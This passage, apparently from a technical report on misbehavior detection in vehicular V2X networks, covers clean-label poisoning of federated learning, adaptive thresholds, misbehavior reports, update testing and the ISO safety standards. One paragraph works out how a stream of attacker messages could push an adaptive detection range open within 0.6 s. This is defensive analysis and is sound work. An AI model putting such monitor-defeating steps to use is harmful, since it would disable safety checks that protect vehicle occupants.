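In clean-label poisoning, the attacker manipulates training inputs but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) focuses on this threat. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) and *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) also deal with attacks on shared training.

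Adaptation inside a single car is the fastest way to update, and the easiest for one sender to influence. Lin and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the range in which a prediction may fall:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the intended share of misses, and eₜ is 1 if the latest observation fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δₜ and widens the range. In the long run, the share of misses approaches δ whatever the data.

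Their monitor predicts collisions and assumes error-free knowledge of the surroundings. An attacker could easily abuse the same rule if it were applied to radio messages. With δ = 5% and γ = 0.01, six misses in a row push δₜ below zero, and the range then includes every value. An attacker sending ten messages a second could therefore disable the check in 0.6 s.

Adaptation can also hide a shift from the monitor. Han and colleagues found that their adapting model adjusted quickly to a lasting change, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high enough to detect the change later. In realistic conditions, the adapting model also predicted worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons. Keeping a frozen copy in a car for monitoring takes few extra computing resources because the Brescia network is small.

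### Reports to a misbehavior authority

Cars can also report suspected misbehavior to a central authority. In Europe, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (TS 103 759, 2026) covers these reports. The 2023 edition describes a service in which trusted stations report local detections to a Misbehaviour Authority, which collects them. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general report format and gives an overview of a system-wide service.

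Filatov's code listing for the ETSI reports includes speed changes that are too large and CAMs sent less than 80% of the specified interval apart. If that interval is the 0.1 s minimum, two messages 0.07 s apart would qualify, but messages slowed to one a second by a car's frozen position would not.

Reports become useful labels only after someone has checked them, because false alarms can far outnumber true ones when misbehavior is rare. Many reports about one sender aren't independent evidence if all the cars run the same detector, because an unfamiliar road can cause the same error in all of them. Attackers can also file false reports against honest cars. An honest car that loses its certificates needs a way to regain them, and 5GAA (2024), an industry association, covers reinstatement in its white paper on misbehavior detection.

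Reports also cover only the messages that detectors flagged. If a network misses replay attacks, it sends no reports about them, so retraining on reports alone won't train it to detect them. The training data also need simulated attacks and a random sample of messages that raised no alarm.

### Testing each update

The team has to repeat the parity test after each update because an update changes several files that must match. If the team retrained the network with a new scaler on messages sent at 10 Hz, but a car downloaded only the new weights, the car's old scaler would put every elapsed time outside the range that the new network was trained on.

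The team should also repeat the closed-loop test, because a detector with better average accuracy can still be more dangerous. If the new network labels more windows correctly but recognizes attacks one window later, that delay alone could use up most of the gap between platoon cars. The team should test the new network on old roads and old attacks too, as Weiß and colleagues did with their old data.

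During a gradual rollout, a platoon will contain several versions of the detector. Any car's alarm breaks up the whole platoon, so one faulty version can cancel the benefit for every car. Running the new version silently beside the old one would reveal many of its false alarms before it controls anything.

If every car adapts its own network, no team can repeat these tests for each version. A safer compromise is to let cars adjust only a few settings, such as alarm thresholds, within limits the team has already tested.

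### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any technical fault because a function can't handle a situation. Under the standard, manufacturers should monitor vehicles in the field for hazards unknown at release, assess the risk and respond. A detector mistaking honest cars for attackers on a new road is one such hazard.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to machine learning in road vehicles. Its measures for operation include monitoring, using field data and repeating safety checks after the model changes. Neither document prescribes a particular shift monitor or a limit on false alarms, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice of both.

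The safety standard ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards such as ISO/SAE 21434. A misbehavior detector falls under both kinds of standard, because the same alarm may come from an attack or from an unfamiliar road. If the safety and security teams investigate alarms separately, each may dismiss a real problem as the other team's responsibility.
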